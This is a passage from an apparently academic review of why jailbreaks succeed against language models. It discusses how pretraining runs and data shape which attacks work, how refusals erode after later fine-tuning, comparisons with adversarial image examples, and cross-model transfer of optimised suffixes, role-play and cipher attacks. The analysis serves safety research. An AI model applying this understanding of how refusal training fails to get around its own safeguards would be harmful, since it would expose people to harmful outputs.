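Pretraining therefore has a large effect on which jailbreaks work, even when safety training is the same. Most of this effect comes from the particular run. When the researchers repeated a run with the same starting values and the same order of data, tiny differences in computation alone lowered the correlation to 0.844. The automatic grader missed many refusals, but the researchers found the same pattern in 1,200 answers they labelled by hand.

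These results don't suggest that all language models share a single flaw. Such a flaw should make models from different pretraining runs fail on the same prompts, but they only partly do. Much of their agreement arises because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest attacks. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each attack and each request on one collection of prompts, the correlation was still 0.95 between models from the same run but fell to 0.42 between models from different runs on the same data. Which attack works on which request therefore depends partly on chance differences between pretraining runs.

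In these small models, chance differences in pretraining seem to affect jailbreaks partly by changing how strongly each prompt triggers refusal. For each prompt, the researchers set the strength of the refusal signal in one model to its value in a model from another run. This raised the agreement between the two models' failures about halfway from the usual level for different runs to the level for copies of the same run. Using values from the wrong prompts made the two models agree less.

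The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the differences in how often models failed overall, as distinct from which prompts they failed on. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the later training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and when a different grader was used, the run accounted for more than the data.

Pretraining can also affect how well safety training lasts. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. After the same instruction training, a version that had ended on safety-related text and one that had ended on ordinary web text refused harmful requests about equally often. After both had the same further training on general preferences, refusals fell by 24.0 percentage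 points in the safety-text version and 32.2 in the web-text version. The tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether the versions would also differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. But a weakness that appears after safety training may depend on a difference in pretraining that earlier refusal rates didn't reveal.

### The comparison with image classifiers

The best reason to suspect a weakness in all learned systems is that image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can be fooled by adversarial examples even though they have no safety training. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly.

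Changes too small to see in any single pixel can together reverse an image classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and chooses its label according to whether the total is positive. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05, and lowering every other pixel by the same amount, increases the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, which can be enough to change the label.

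Deciding whether to refuse a request is also a kind of classification, and optimised suffixes attack it in much the same way, through many small changes that a search program chooses for their combined effect. Role-play and persuasion are less similar, because they change the prompt in ways that anyone can see and understand, and people can write them without a search program.

The outcomes also differ. A classifier that labels a cat as a lorry produces a useless error, whereas a jailbroken model that gives working instructions for a crime is using an ability it has. The analogy can explain why the model fails to refuse, but the harmful answer comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

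Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but image jailbreaks usually fail to transfer between chatbots that read images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes this failure to each model converting images into its own internal form, whereas text reaches different models in a shared form, as tokens.

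An earlier version of that work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), tested the idea with attacks that directly alter a model's internal representations. These attacks worked on the models they were designed for but did not transfer to other models, in both image classifiers and language models. Image attacks could transfer between chatbots whose internal representations were similar enough. Text jailbreaks may therefore transfer partly because models receive the same words, so their transfer is weaker evidence of a shared flaw.

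### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Chang and colleagues mainly compared models that had the same safety training but came from different pretraining runs, and found a correlation of about 0.8 in which jailbreaks work. The most needed comparison is the reverse, between models from the same pretraining run with different safety training. A correlation of 0.95 between those models would mean that pretraining matters more than safety training, while a correlation of 0.5 would point to safety training instead.

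Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for three of their models with examples from other public datasets. The gap between copies of the same run and different runs barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175), so the pattern is not peculiar to one dataset. But each gap was measured between models with the same safety data, so it doesn't show how much the choice of data matters. Future experiments should also vary the training method more, for instance by comparing ordinary refusal training with training to recover from a harmful start, or with safety material introduced throughout pretraining. They should use larger models too, since models with a billion parameters may be too small to read many ciphers.

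Another experiment could train a model to follow an arbitrary rule, such as refusing all questions about gardening, using the same methods and number of examples as safety training. Researchers could then disguise gardening questions with role-play, code or long conversations. If the disguises worked about as well as they do for harmful requests, the weakness would lie in how models learn any restriction of this kind. If they worked much less well, the cause would more likely be something particular to harmful requests, such as the difficulty of deciding which requests count as harmful.
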